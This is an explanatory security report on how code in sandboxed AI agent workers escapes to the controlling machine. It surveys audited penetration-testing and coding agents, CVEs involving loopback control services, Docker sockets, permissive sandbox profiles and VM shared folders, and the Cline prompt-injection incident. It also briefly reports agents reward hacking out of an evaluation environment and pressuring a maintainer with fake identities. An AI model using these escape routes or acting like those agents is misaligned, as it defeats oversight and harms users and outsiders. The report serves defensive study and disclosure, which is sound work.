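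Some helpers do need the host, though, such as one that shows desktop notifications, and an editor's developers can't easily confine extensions that other companies wrote. For those cases, Lisichkin wants editors to stop automatically running configuration that an agent wrote. To do that, the editor would need to know who wrote each file. Most file systems don't record whether a change came from the user or an agent running under the user's account, so the orchestrator would have to keep that record for the editor to check.

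These measures apply to programs that run files automatically, but a coding agent mainly produces code that someone intends to run. Pasquini and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide malicious code in a script the user asked for and is likely to try on the host. No rule about configuration files would catch this, so the user has to review the script or run it in a sandbox.

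## Why can sandboxed code still reach the controlling machine?

An escape through a shared file has to wait until a program on the host reads what the agent wrote. Code in a worker can also reach the host directly, often with a single request to a program already running there. In many published cases, the sandbox blocked everything its developers had configured it to block, but they had left open an interface, a background service or a permitted command that could act on the worker's behalf.

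### Control interfaces within the worker's reach

An orchestrator usually has a control interface that receives the user's messages and settings from a chat window or web page. Anyone who can reach that interface and pass its checks can direct the agent.

#### AIRecon

AIRecon, one of the penetration-testing agents that Pasquini and colleagues audited, ran its orchestrator on the host and its worker in a container. Containers normally have their own network, but AIRecon's worker shared the host's. A program in the worker could therefore connect to services meant only for the host, including the orchestrator's chat interface, which required no login.

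Pasquini and colleagues found that an attacker in the worker could use this interface to send the model a message as the user. The message could ask the model to use a tool that runs Python code. AIRecon's ordinary command tool ran in the worker, but the Python tool ran inside the orchestrator's process, so the attacker's code ran on the host.

The model had little reason to refuse what looked like a direct request from the user. Tracking the text's provenance inside the orchestrator wouldn't have helped, because the orchestrator would have recorded the user as the source from the start.

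Any of three changes would have kept this attack from reaching the host. The developers could have given the worker a separate network, made the chat interface require a secret that the worker didn't have, or run the Python tool in the worker. With only the last change, the attacker could still have given the agent orders.

Penetration-testing agents do need unusual network access. Identifying a remote machine's operating system, for example, involves sending specially built packets, which containers can't do by default. But Docker, the software that runs these containers, has a separate permission for sending them. STRIX, another of the audited agents, grants it without sharing the host's network.

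#### RedAmon's scanning service

RedAmon's worker was on the same internal network as a service that starts reconnaissance scans. The service's only protection was a CORS policy, which browsers enforce to limit which websites can read a server's replies. Programs other than browsers can ignore it.

The service also let callers choose where it fetched its settings, which named the container image (packaged software) to run for a port scan. An attacker in the worker could therefore make the service start a container of the attacker's choice on the host's network, where the container could contact services that accept connections only from the host. Pasquini and colleagues class this as a partial escape because it gave access to the host's network without running programs directly on the host.

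They recommend separate networks and authentication for such interfaces. Authentication would have to use a new secret, because RedAmon's worker already had the platform's internal key. The service should also take its settings from a fixed address, so that even an authenticated caller cannot choose the image.

#### DeepSeek Harness

DeepSeek Harness is an open-source coding agent that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in August 2026. A command that the agent ran could turn off its own sandbox. The agent's user interface relies on a web service on the developer's computer, and that service can change the sandbox settings.

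OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533* reports that DeepSeek Harness's sandbox limited where commands could write files but let them use the network, including loopback, the connection a computer makes to itself. A single shell command could therefore make the service lift the sandbox and stop asking for approval. The command needed no approval because DeepSeek Harness asked the user to approve only explicit requests to leave the sandbox.

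The service tried to identify trusted requests by reading the Host header, which states the address the caller wants to reach, and accepting those with a local address. This works against hostile websites because a browser sets the header to the real address, but other programs can put any address in it.

OX criticises the service for never checking where a connection really came from. Such a check would have stopped remote attackers, but not the agent's own commands, which came from the same machine. Stopping those requires either blocking loopback connections from the sandbox or requiring a secret to connect. The secret works only if code in the sandbox cannot read it, and on macOS this sandbox restricted only writing, not reading.

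OX compared two sessions with the same default settings. A command to write outside the project failed in one session but succeeded in the other, which had first called the service. The log contained no approval request and recorded the policy change as made by the user, which could have misled anyone investigating later.

If the service's port was reachable from elsewhere, for example through a tunnel, an outsider could also control the agent and download every stored conversation without a key. OX reported the flaw on August 24, and DeepSeek released a fix three days later in version 0.1.2-alpha.1. OX tested that version and confirmed that the attack no longer worked.

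#### AutoJack

An attack on AutoGen Studio, an interface for prototyping groups of agents built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework, needed only a web page, without any attacker code already in the worker. Microsoft (2026) calls the attack AutoJack and traces it to three weaknesses in a development version.

The most serious flaw was in a connection for starting tool servers. AutoGen Studio started whatever program the request named, without checking that it was a tool server. The general login check skipped this connection because the connection's own code was supposed to check callers. That code never did, so turning on authentication didn't protect the connection.

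The remaining defence was a rule that accepted connections only from pages served by the same computer. According to Microsoft, this stops a hostile page in a person's browser but not one in a browser that an agent runs on that computer. This explanation seems incomplete, since a browser normally reports the site a page came from, whether a person or an agent is using it. But the rule can't protect against an agent's other tools, because a program that isn't a browser can report any site.

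In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asked an agent to summarise a page, and a script in the page started the calculator under the developer's account. The model only had to open the page, not follow any instructions on it. Microsoft notes that its prompt-injection filter might stop an agent from being steered to such a page but doesn't intercept the script.

The developers fixed the flaw by storing each tool server's details inside AutoGen Studio and refusing connections that don't match a stored entry. They also removed the exemption from the login check. The vulnerable code never reached the published package, so the flaw affected only people who had built the software from its development branch. Microsoft recommends allowing only listed programs to run as tool servers, and running the browsing agent under a different operating-system account from the developer's.

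INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) describes a similar flaw in a bridge that connects an agent framework to the coding agent OpenCode. The bridge approved any caller whose command line contained the file path of a trusted helper. Like the Host header check, this relied on information that the caller controlled. Untrusted code in the sandbox could therefore use tools on the host, including tools for looking up secrets, even if the model had not requested a tool call. Version 1.0.28 fixed the flaw.

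### What access to Docker grants

Docker's daemon starts and manages containers, and it normally runs as root, with full control of the machine. Other programs send it requests through the Docker socket, a connection point that looks like a file.

A program that can use the Docker socket can request a container that includes any folder on the host, or the whole file system. According to Docker's security documentation, the container can then change those files without restriction. On an ordinary Linux installation, access to the socket therefore amounts to root access to the host. Docker advises letting only trusted users control the daemon. It also offers a mode that runs the daemon without root privileges, which reduces the access a caller can gain.

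Early versions of Docker accepted requests on a loopback network port. Version 0.5.2 replaced it with the socket, because a website could make the user's browser send requests to the port. AutoJack exploited much the same weakness years later.

The operating system can check a socket's file permissions before it lets a program connect. But these permissions depend on the user account, and a coding agent usually runs under the developer's account. The Docker daemon can then become a confused deputy. It accepts the agent's request because the developer is allowed to use Docker, and changes files that the sandbox stops the agent from changing directly.

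#### Sockets placed inside the sandbox

Some agents mount the socket where an attacker can reach it. DarkMoon, another penetration-testing agent, mounted it in the container where its model runs commands. PentAGI mounted it in its main agent container, and the example configuration enabled this by default, so people who followed the quick-start instructions created a way out of the container without choosing to.

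Pasquini and colleagues say that mounting the Docker socket removes the sandbox's separation by design. An attacker needs no flaw in Docker or the operating system's kernel, because the Docker daemon is working as intended. The fix is to keep the socket out of any container where the agent or an attacker can run code.

Even a sandbox built to confine coding agents used to mount the socket automatically. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), a post by the sandbox's maintainer, explains why it stopped. Since version 1.16.0, users have to turn the socket on themselves and see a warning. This fixes the default, but anyone who turns the socket on still gives the agent the daemon's authority.

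#### Three coding agents and three responses

The socket can also be a problem when nobody has placed it inside the sandbox. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, tested Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI on Macs with Docker Desktop, Docker's application for personal computers. All three sandboxes limited where the agent's process could write, but the agent could still contact the daemon when network access was on.

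The daemon could then start a container with access to the user's whole home folder, including login keys and browser data. The sandbox couldn't block writes to that folder because they happened in Docker's own virtual machine. An attacker could use this access to plant a command that would run the next time the user opened a terminal.

Only Cursor issued a fix, under the advisory GHSA-v4xv-rqh3-w9mc. NIST's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) appears to describe the same flaw. It rates the severity 7.7 out of 10 and lists version 3.0.0 as the fix. According to this record, the attack required Docker Desktop, a command-line tool for development containers, and automatic command execution in the sandbox.

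OpenAI agreed that Codex shouldn't behave this way and paid Lisichkin a reward, but declined to assign a CVE. It said Codex's current permission system blocks sockets unless the user's profile explicitly allows them. Lisichkin's test enabled only the general network setting, so the two accounts may concern different versions of Codex.

If Codex does require separate permission for the Docker socket, OpenAI's position is reasonable, because users who grant it have chosen to allow access to Docker. Someone who turns on network access to download packages probably hasn't made that choice. Gemini CLI only documents the risk, which leaves users to protect themselves.

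### Policies with gaps

A sandbox also needs a policy that defines which actions to allow. The policy can be wrong even if the operating system enforces it perfectly.

#### Codex's list of safe commands

Codex had a list of commands that it treated as safe whatever their arguments, and it ran them outside the sandbox without the user's approval. One was `git show`, which normally displays information about a change to a project. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) showed that `git show` also has an option that writes to a file.

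Planted text could therefore get Codex to overwrite the project's Git settings. The next time the user ran a routine command to compare changes, Git would run a program the attacker had chosen, with the user's full privileges. In the same demonstration, Codex asked for approval before it used a common download tool, which wasn't on the list. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0, four weeks after Fogel's report.

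The list caused so much damage because commands on it skipped both the approval step and the sandbox. Codex could have run these commands in the sandbox without asking for approval, which would have prevented writes outside the project. Git's settings file would still have needed separate protection because it is inside the project.

Fogel suggests checking a command's arguments as well as its name, but notes that Git has many options and developers would have to examine each one. Requiring approval for every Git command is safer but more tedious. Developers could also override the dangerous setting whenever the agent runs Git, but this blocks only one way of using the file the attacker wrote.

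The team that first assessed the report couldn't reproduce the attack, because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel replied that the same prompt can produce different results. If a model refuses nine times out of ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker with ten attempts has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

#### Antigravity's permissive starting point

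The sandbox in Google's Antigravity uses Seatbelt, a macOS feature that applies a written profile to a process. A profile can allow everything except the actions it lists, or forbid everything except the actions it lists. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, found that the profile in Antigravity 1.15.8 allowed everything by default.

The agent could contact Launch Services, the part of macOS that opens applications and starts them outside the caller's sandbox. As a safeguard, macOS marks files that a sandboxed process creates, and Launch Services won't run them. But Antigravity's sandbox profile didn't block an operation that let the agent get around the mark, so the agent could run a program outside the sandbox with the user's privileges.

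The attack required Antigravity's Secure Mode, which is on by default, to be off. The terminal sandbox also had to be on, and the user had to have chosen to run commands without approval. These conditions reduce the number of people affected, but they also describe a user who turned on the sandbox to avoid approving every command.

Lisichkin proposes a profile that forbids everything by default. If the developers forget to allow an operation the agent needs, the agent stops working properly, whereas if they forget to forbid one under Antigravity's profile, the agent may be able to use it to escape. The drawback is a period of unexplained crashes and hangs while the developers find out what the agent needs. Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI already forbade everything by default but were still vulnerable through Docker, because their profiles restricted the agent's process and not the Docker daemon.

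#### A sandbox switch for the model

OpenClaude, an open-source coding agent, let the model decide whether a command ran in the sandbox. According to Rapid7's entry on the flaw, CVE-2026-42074, the shell tool had a parameter for turning the sandbox off, and OpenClaude honoured it by default. A model that followed planted instructions could therefore run any command on the host, even though the project treated the model as untrusted in its threat model. Version 0.5.1 fixed the flaw.

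Fogel describes an earlier Codex flaw with a similar cause. Codex based the sandbox's write permissions on a working folder that the model supplied, so the model could change where it was allowed to write. In both products, the sandbox enforced its policy correctly, but the policy came from the component it was supposed to restrict. Developers can let a model request more access if the user or a fixed rule decides whether to grant it.

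### When the isolation layer itself fails

#### An error message that was a live object

Enclave-vm is a sandbox for JavaScript code written by AI agents. It separates untrusted code from the host within the JavaScript runtime that executes both. OSV's *CVE-2026-22686* (2026) reports that when a tool call failed, enclave-vm gave the sandboxed code an error object that belonged to the host.

JavaScript objects link to the objects they inherit features from. The sandboxed code could follow these links from the error to a function that creates new code on the host's side. An attacker could deliberately cause the failure and then run code with access to the host's files, network and environment variables. OSV lists a severity of 10.0, the highest possible score, and a fix in version 2.7.0.

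In a language-level sandbox like this, an object reference works like an object capability. It lets the holder do whatever the object can do and reach anything accessible from it. The developers meant to share a description of an error, but they shared a reference that sandboxed code could use to reach the whole host. It is safer to copy the error's text into a new object that belongs to the sandbox.

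#### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that can work with folders on the user's computer. Its local mode ran the agent in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel normally doesn't affect the host's.

This virtual machine also had write access to the Mac's files. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that only the virtual machine's root account was supposed to have this access. Researchers at the security company Accomplish AI used a Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2026-46331, to give the agent's ordinary account root privileges. The agent could then reach everything the logged-in Mac user could, including login keys and cloud credentials.

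The attack didn't have to break the virtualisation software because the shared folder was already a way out, protected only by the account permissions inside the virtual machine. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users were exposed before it published the findings on July 23, 2026.

The Linux developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June. Anthropic made cloud execution the default for Cowork, which TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* describes as a partial mitigation. According to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*, people who still run the agent locally remain exposed, and Accomplish AI advises them to restrict which folders it can access.

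Installing the kernel fix in the virtual machine closes this route. But if the virtual machine can still write to all the user's files, the next flaw that gives the agent root will have the same result. Sharing only the folders needed for the task would limit the damage from either flaw.

### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

The main kinds of isolation differ in how much the worker and host share. The table describes typical setups, but developers can add more connections between the worker and host in any of them.

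| Type | What the worker shares with the host | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Language-level sandbox | Usually the same process and memory, and always the kernel | Every object passed into the sandbox |
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel and whatever files, network access and services the policy allows | The policy and the kernel |
| Container | The kernel and any folders, sockets or networks the developer adds | The kernel and the container's settings |
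| Virtual machine | The hardware, the virtualisation software and any shared folders or networks | The virtualisation software and the settings for sharing |
| Remote execution | None of the user's hardware, but a connection for commands and results | The remote provider's isolation and the connection back |

Language-level sandboxes start quickly and make it easy to exchange data with the host. This easy exchange is also a weakness, because a single object exposed by mistake can give sandboxed code a way to reach the host.

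Operating-system sandboxes such as Seatbelt suit coding agents because they let the agent use the developer's existing tools and files. But the agent still runs as a process on the host. Lisichkin argues that this is the wrong kind of isolation for an agent, because a process that shares the host's kernel will always have something to attack.

By default, Docker gives each container its own view of running processes and its own network, and removes many of the powers that root normally has. Developers often restore some of those powers. The penetration-testing agent CAI ran its production container in privileged mode, which removes most of these restrictions, and Pasquini and colleagues found four independent ways to get root access on the host from inside that container.

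Containers are also poorly suited to agents that need to run containers themselves, because developers are tempted to use privileged mode or share the host's Docker socket. A post on Docker's website recommends small virtual machines instead, each with its own kernel and Docker daemon. Docker sells such a product, but the argument is sound because the agent can fully control its own daemon without gaining control of the host's.

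In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, published by the security company Trail of Bits, Dinaburg (2026) concludes that developers can no longer assume a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently capable agent.

Remote execution protects the user's computer the most. If Cowork's agent had become root on a remote machine with no connection to the user's disk, it would have found only the files and credentials sent there for the task. The provider still has to protect the remote host, which often serves many customers, with one of the other kinds of isolation. The user also has to send the provider any files the agent works on.

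### Why stronger isolation can't close an open interface

The attack on AIRecon used the worker's access to the chat interface and did not depend on a weakness in the container. If the developers had replaced the container with a virtual machine that could connect to the same interface, an attacker in the machine could have sent the same message, and the orchestrator would have run the same Python code. A remote worker with a tunnel to the interface would have been no safer.

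Let p be the probability that an attacker breaks the isolation, and q the probability that they get through an interface that leads to the host. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

Better isolation reduces p, the chance that code breaks out of the sandbox. But if the interface accepts requests from anyone and runs whatever they ask for, then q, the chance that code gets through the interface, is 1. P, the overall chance that the code reaches the controlling machine, is then also 1, however small p is. Once the developers have closed the interface, q is close to 0 and stronger isolation substantially lowers P.

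SecurityWeek reports that a flaw in Docker Desktop for Windows and Mac, CVE-2025-9074, let a malicious container contact Docker's engine and start more containers, even if nobody had given it access to Docker's socket. On Windows, an attacker could use this to become an administrator of the host. Docker's optional Enhanced Container Isolation didn't prevent the attack. Docker has since released a patch.

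The kind of isolation still matters if it changes which interfaces the worker can reach. On Linux, DeepSeek Harness separated the agent's processes from the host's but let them share the host's network. A container with its own network would have had its own loopback interface, so a request to the loopback address would not have reached the orchestrator. In this respect, an ordinary container is safer than a virtual machine with a forwarded port, even though the virtual machine has a separate kernel.

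Developers can't close every connection, because the orchestrator has to receive the worker's results. A flaw like AppAgent's can therefore expose the host even when the worker is a remote machine.

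## How common are these failures, and have they caused harm?

Three studies each looked at a group of agents, and in the two that report how many they examined, most had a serious flaw. Advisories about single products can't show how common a flaw is, because researchers mostly publish attacks that work.

### The audit of twelve penetration-testing agents

Pasquini and colleagues chose twelve open-source penetration-testing agents as the most popular available in June 2026. They installed each one in its default configuration but turned on any optional sandbox or guardrail. They also assumed that operators had changed any default passwords and wiped the worker between jobs, even if the documentation didn't ask for this. The attacker controlled only the system under test and knew nothing about the operator or the agent.

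| Outcome for the attacker | Agents |
|---|---|
| Using the agent's worker against any target, despite guardrails | 12 of 12 |
| Access to secrets | 11 of 12 |
| Control that outlasts a reset of the worker | 10 of 12 |
| Some form of escape to the host | 10 of 12 |
| Full code execution on the host | 8 of 12 |

The paper's text gives eight for the last row, but its summary table appears to list nine agents. The table distinguishes outcomes that always follow from those that are likely but depend on outside factors, and the ninth agent is probably PentestGPT, in the second group. The paper describes full sandbox escapes for five agents, and three more had no sandbox, which makes eight. It describes no escape to the host for PentestGPT and only a partial escape for RedAmon.

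These totals include three agents that had no sandbox for an attacker to escape. Of the nine agents with a sandbox, five had a route to full control of the host. Only STRIX and Artemis kept attackers off the host entirely, though attackers still obtained Artemis's model keys.

Seven of the twelve agents had guardrails, such as RedAmon's list of about 150 sensitive domains that it must not contact. An attacker who could run code in the worker could bypass all of them, because the orchestrator checked only the model's tool calls and nothing checked the worker's network activity. The limits need to apply to that activity.

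Planted programs ran in 176 of 180 trials (97.8 percent), but this figure covers only the attacker's entry into the worker. The trials used reconstructions of ten of the agents in a shared test framework. In the four failed trials, the model refused to begin the penetration test. The researchers showed that a route existed for the later steps but did not measure how often it would work.

The share of agents with full code execution on the host, 8 of 12, may also overstate the share of operators at risk. Those eight agents make up 67 percent of the sample but had only 45 percent of its GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that people give to software projects and a rough guide to use. STRIX, the best protected of the twelve, had about a third of the stars.

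Developers often relax container restrictions on penetration-testing agents to give them low-level network access, so other kinds of agents probably fail at a different rate.

### Two studies of coding agents

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents. Four were extensions for the VS Code editor, and four were separate applications or part of their vendors' own editors. The researchers intercepted messages between the agents and their models, read source code where it was public and reverse-engineered some of the rest.

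An attack counted as complete only if planted text led to serious damage without the user approving or doing anything further. By this standard, an attacker could run commands on the user's computer through five of the agents and steal files from anywhere on it through four. The planted text could be in a web page, a bug report or even the name of a file in third-party code.

Several of these attacks bypassed an approval prompt rather than a container. One agent kept the setting that turns approval on or off in the project folder, where the agent could change it. Another let the model decide by default whether a command needed approval, so planted text could influence the decision. A third accepted any command line that contained the name of a permitted command. In each case, the fix is to let ordinary code outside the model's control decide, using protected settings and the command that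 will actually run.

The study also includes a small survey of VS Code extensions, which one of the agents allowed to decide whether their own tools needed the user's approval. Of the ten most-installed extensions that offered such tools, seven did not ask for approval. One of the seven was a Microsoft search extension, even though the agent's built-in tool for fetching web pages always asked. The researchers selected the extensions by popularity, not by whether an attack worked, so this figure comes closer to measuring how common a weakness is than most figures in the field.

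The headline total of 15 security issues is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues left out reports that vendors considered intended behaviour, so the total depends partly on vendors' judgement. Two of the 15 had received CVE numbers, and ten still had the status "reported". The researchers are withholding the agents' names and versions while disclosure continues, which protects users but prevents them from finding out whether they are affected.

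The third study was *Bad Vibes*, a talk that Ashkenazi and Tsukerman gave at the security conference Black Hat Asia in 2026. They described 26 reports of command injection, 43 of faulty file protection and 13 of sandbox escapes, across 22 products. They had sent vendors more than 80 reports before they stopped counting.

Most of the bugs came from a few recurring mistakes. Some agents approved a harmless command without noticing a second one attached to it. Others protected a sensitive file under one spelling of its path but not under another. Sandboxes also failed more often than the count of 13 sandbox escapes suggests. Approved commands and the agents' own file tools usually run outside the sandbox, so most of the other bugs bypass it too.

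One escape used two components that each looked safe alone. Code in the sandbox could create a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, but couldn't follow it out of the project. The agent's file tool ran outside the sandbox and followed such links, though it couldn't create them. The tool needs to check where a link finally leads at the moment it writes. Lee and colleagues independently found that most of their agents also mishandled such links.

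The talk's figures also show why CVE counts are a poor way to compare products' security. None of the ten reports Ashkenazi and Tsukerman sent about Codex had a CVE number, while both of their reports about Cline, another coding agent, had one reserved. A buyer who counted CVEs would conclude that Cline was less secure than Codex. The speakers say that most large vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVE numbers. They also say their reports earned them about $50,000 in rewards.

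### Which channels failed, and which vendors repaired them

The table lists scaffolds in which researchers found a way to reach the orchestrator or the host. "Unknown" means that the audit of penetration-testing agents has no information on whether the developers have fixed the flaw.

| Scaffold | Layout | Isolation | Channel that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METATRON, nebula, xalgorix | No separate worker | None | Any command the agent runs | Unknown |
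| PentestGPT | One container | Docker | Writable settings volume | Unknown |
| CAI | Orchestrator in a container | Docker in privileged mode | Container's extra powers | Unknown |
| PentAGI | Orchestrator in a container | Docker | Docker socket | Unknown |
| DarkMoon | Commands run in a container | Docker | Docker socket | Unknown |
| RedAmon | Separate containers | Docker | Scanning service | Unknown |
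| AIRecon | Orchestrator on host, worker in container | Docker with the host's network | Chat interface | Unknown |
| PentestAgent | Orchestrator on host, worker in container | Docker | Shared settings folder | Unknown |
| AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, MobA | Orchestrator on host, worker on phone | Separate device | Typed text in a shell command | None reported |
| Claude Code | Orchestrator on host, sandboxed commands | Operating-system sandbox | Settings file that didn't exist yet | Fixed in 2.1.2 |
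| Cursor | Orchestrator on host, sandboxed commands | Operating-system sandbox | Project files, Docker socket | Fixed in 3.0.0 and 3.1.2 |
| Codex | Orchestrator on host, sandboxed commands | Operating-system sandbox | List of safe commands, settings folder, Docker socket | First fixed in 0.95.0; OpenAI classed the others as informational |
| Gemini CLI | Orchestrator on host, sandboxed commands | Container or operating-system sandbox | User's settings folder, Docker socket | No fix for the folder by April 2026; Google documents the socket risk |
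| Antigravity | Orchestrator on host, sandboxed commands | Operating-system sandbox | Editor task file, permissive profile | None reported |
| DeepSeek Harness | Orchestrator on host, sandboxed commands | Operating-system sandbox | Local control service | Fixed in 0.1.2-alpha.1 |
| OpenClaude | Orchestrator on host, sandboxed commands | Sandbox the model could turn off | Tool parameter | Fixed in 0.5.1 |
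| Claude Cowork | Agent in a virtual machine on the host | Virtual machine | Shared folders, through a kernel flaw | Kernel fixed; cloud is now the default |

Every layout in the table failed in at least one case, so moving the orchestrator into a container or onto another machine doesn't guarantee protection. But Claude Cowork is the only entry where the attacker needed a flaw in an operating system's kernel. In the others, the attacker used a connection, permission or trusted file that the isolation left available. Researchers tend to look for such routes first because they are easier to find than kernel flaws, so the table isn't evidence that isolation technology itself rarely fails.

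Whether a vendor fixes a problem depends heavily on whether it accepts the problem as a flaw, which Cursor did more often than OpenAI or Google. A missing fix may therefore reflect a disagreement about what the sandbox should guarantee, which matters to users who rely on the sandbox.

### What the counts can show

None of the three studies used a random sample of agents in use, so a margin of error around "10 of 12" would not capture the main source of uncertainty. The slides from the Black Hat talk also list only the products with findings, and leave out any that the speakers tested without success. The talk's figures can therefore show that the same bugs recur, but not what share of coding agents have them.

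The studies also differ in what counts as success and how much access the attacker starts with. Lee and colleagues counted an attack only if outside content led to damage the user had not approved. In the mobile study, the attacker could install an app on the phone, while Cymulate's researchers assumed that hostile code was already running in the sandbox. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI appear in several sets of findings, so adding the totals would count some products more than once.

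Commercial interests may influence what researchers look for and how they present it. Pasquini and colleagues work at Cracken, which sells an AI security platform, and the two Black Hat speakers work at Palo Alto Networks, a security company. But Lee and colleagues, who work at the South Korean university KAIST, found similar weaknesses, and vendors have fixed many of the reported flaws. Commercial bias is therefore unlikely to explain the main findings. The audit also names the exact version of each agent, so others can check its results.

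Even a perfect audit of every agent wouldn't give the rate of compromise in use. For a single job, that rate depends on three things:

P = h × e × r.

Here h is the probability that the agent meets hostile content, e is the probability that this content lets an attacker into the worker, and r is the probability that the attacker then reaches the host. Pasquini and colleagues assumed a hostile target, which sets h to 1, measured e at about 0.98, and looked for routes that make r greater than zero. If r were 1 but only one target in 10,000 were hostile, an attacker would reach the host in about one job in 10,000. None of the studies estimates h for agents in ordinary use, and it could easily vary more than e or r.

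Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint both found instructions aimed at AI agents on the live web. Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages per month, concentrating on sites such as blogs and forums, while Forcepoint looked for typical injection phrases. So h is above zero for agents that browse, but these findings don't show how often an agent reads such a page, obeys it or has the authority to cause harm.

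### An attack that reached Cline's users

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against treating what is feasible in a laboratory as evidence of what happens in practice. He sorts attack evidence into four levels. Level A covers controlled experiments, and level B covers security-relevant behaviour in unmodified systems. Level C requires something that happened outside the laboratory, such as real damage, a confirmed malicious artifact or the compromise of a real system. Level D covers hypotheses. Most findings about agents and their orchestrators belong to levels A and B, but an attack on Cline in early 2026 fits level C.

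In December 2025, Cline's developers set up Claude to sort new issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account could file on the project's page. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a misconfiguration gave Claude excessive permissions, so an instruction planted in an issue's title could let an attacker run arbitrary code.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) traces what followed, with help from an AI tool. In late January, an unknown person filed an issue with instructions in its title, and Claude ran the attacker's code. The code altered a cache of files that Cline's nightly release process also used. When that process loaded the files, it leaked the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

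The attack therefore combined prompt injection with shared storage. The agent that sorted issues did not need the publishing credentials, but it could change files that a more trusted process would later load. Denying the agent the ability to run commands would have stopped the attack, as would keeping its cache separate from the release process.

On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed the tool also got OpenClaw without asking for it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer developers may have been affected than the headline implies, because automated systems also download packages and one person can download the same package several times.

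Cline could have prevented this release. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw privately on 1 January and, according to Bargury, got no response. The attacker apparently found the flaw through Khan's public test project. Cline's developers fixed it about half an hour after Khan published it on 9 February, but a credential stolen in January still worked eight days later. When an agent's environment may have leaked a credential, developers need to replace the credential as well as fix the flaw that exposed it.

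Opinions differ on how malicious the attack was. Cline states that the release delivered no malicious code, while OSV's entry for it, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), is titled "Malicious code in cline (npm)". Bargury thinks a bug hunter was demonstrating the flaw. This is plausible because the main program was unchanged, OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the same account had tested another company's repository that invited people to look for vulnerabilities. But the attacker still stole real credentials and installed software on people's computers without their consent.

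### Incidents with a different cause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents crossed from an isolated evaluation environment into outside systems, although no outside attacker had planted anything. Paganini (2026), in *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests*, attributes the incident to reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score by unintended means.

*AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) discusses the incident alongside others that occurred during tests by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. In the institute's test, an agent created fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. These cases are evidence that failed containment can affect outsiders, but they don't show how often hostile content gains an orchestrator's authority.

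In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. When developers installed one, malware ran on their computers and used the AI coding agents already installed there to help search for secrets. The malware had the developer's authority from the start, so no content had to cross from a worker to an orchestrator. Isolating the worker more strongly wouldn't have helped, because the malware was already running on the host. Stopping this attack required preventing the malware from running or limiting what it and the agents it called could access.

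The Cline attack seems to be the only publicly confirmed case, outside of tests, in which an outsider used an agent's observations to take over its orchestrator or host, and malicious intent remains unproven in that case. Demonstrated attacks therefore far outnumber known cases of harm.

The difference may exist because attackers find ordinary phishing and stolen passwords easier, because models refuse many of the planted instructions, or because victims don't notice the attacks. The last possibility is worth taking seriously because some of these attacks leave misleading records, as the one on DeepSeek Harness did. Pasquini and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a penetration-testing agent's worker against other targets without anything appearing in the user interface, so an operator would have to inspect the container's raw system logs to notice.

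The evidence in the Cline case was also nearly lost. The attacker closed the issue about five minutes after filing it and changed its title to "user error". The issue is no longer on GitHub, but Bargury recovered it from a public archive of GitHub activity. There is no such archive for an agent that reads a company's private email or documents, so an investigator would depend on whatever records the company had kept.

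## Which design rules keep the orchestrator out of reach?

Pasquini and colleagues end their audit of penetration-testing agents by proposing an architecture meant to keep an attacker who controls the worker from gaining anything else. It assumes that an attacker will eventually run code in the worker, because no practical restriction on an agent can rule out every way of fooling its model. Making models harder to fool is still worthwhile, but the host's safety shouldn't depend on it.

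### Where the rules come from

Most of the rules are older than language models. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at MIT, published eight principles for protecting information in shared computers. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Six apply directly to agents:

- Give every program only the privileges it needs (least privilege).
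- Refuse access unless a rule permits it (fail-safe defaults). A missing permission soon shows up because something legitimate stops working, whereas a missing prohibition can go unnoticed.
- Check every access, and be wary of relying on the remembered results of earlier checks (complete mediation).
- Share as little machinery as possible between users, because anything shared can carry information between them (least common mechanism).
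- Keep the protective code small and simple enough to inspect line by line (economy of mechanism).
- Make protection so easy to use that people apply it correctly by habit (psychological acceptability).

The startup-task attack on code editors is a failure of complete mediation, because the editor relied on an old decision to trust the folder.

Saltzer and Schroeder regarded the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one needs careful review, which may show that the risk is acceptable.

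#### Dividing a program in two

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman turned least privilege into a method for dividing a program. Their example was OpenSSH, which lets people log in to remote computers. Its server needed full control of the machine to check passwords and open terminals, but it also read data from anyone who connected. A bug in the code that read this data could give a stranger full control.

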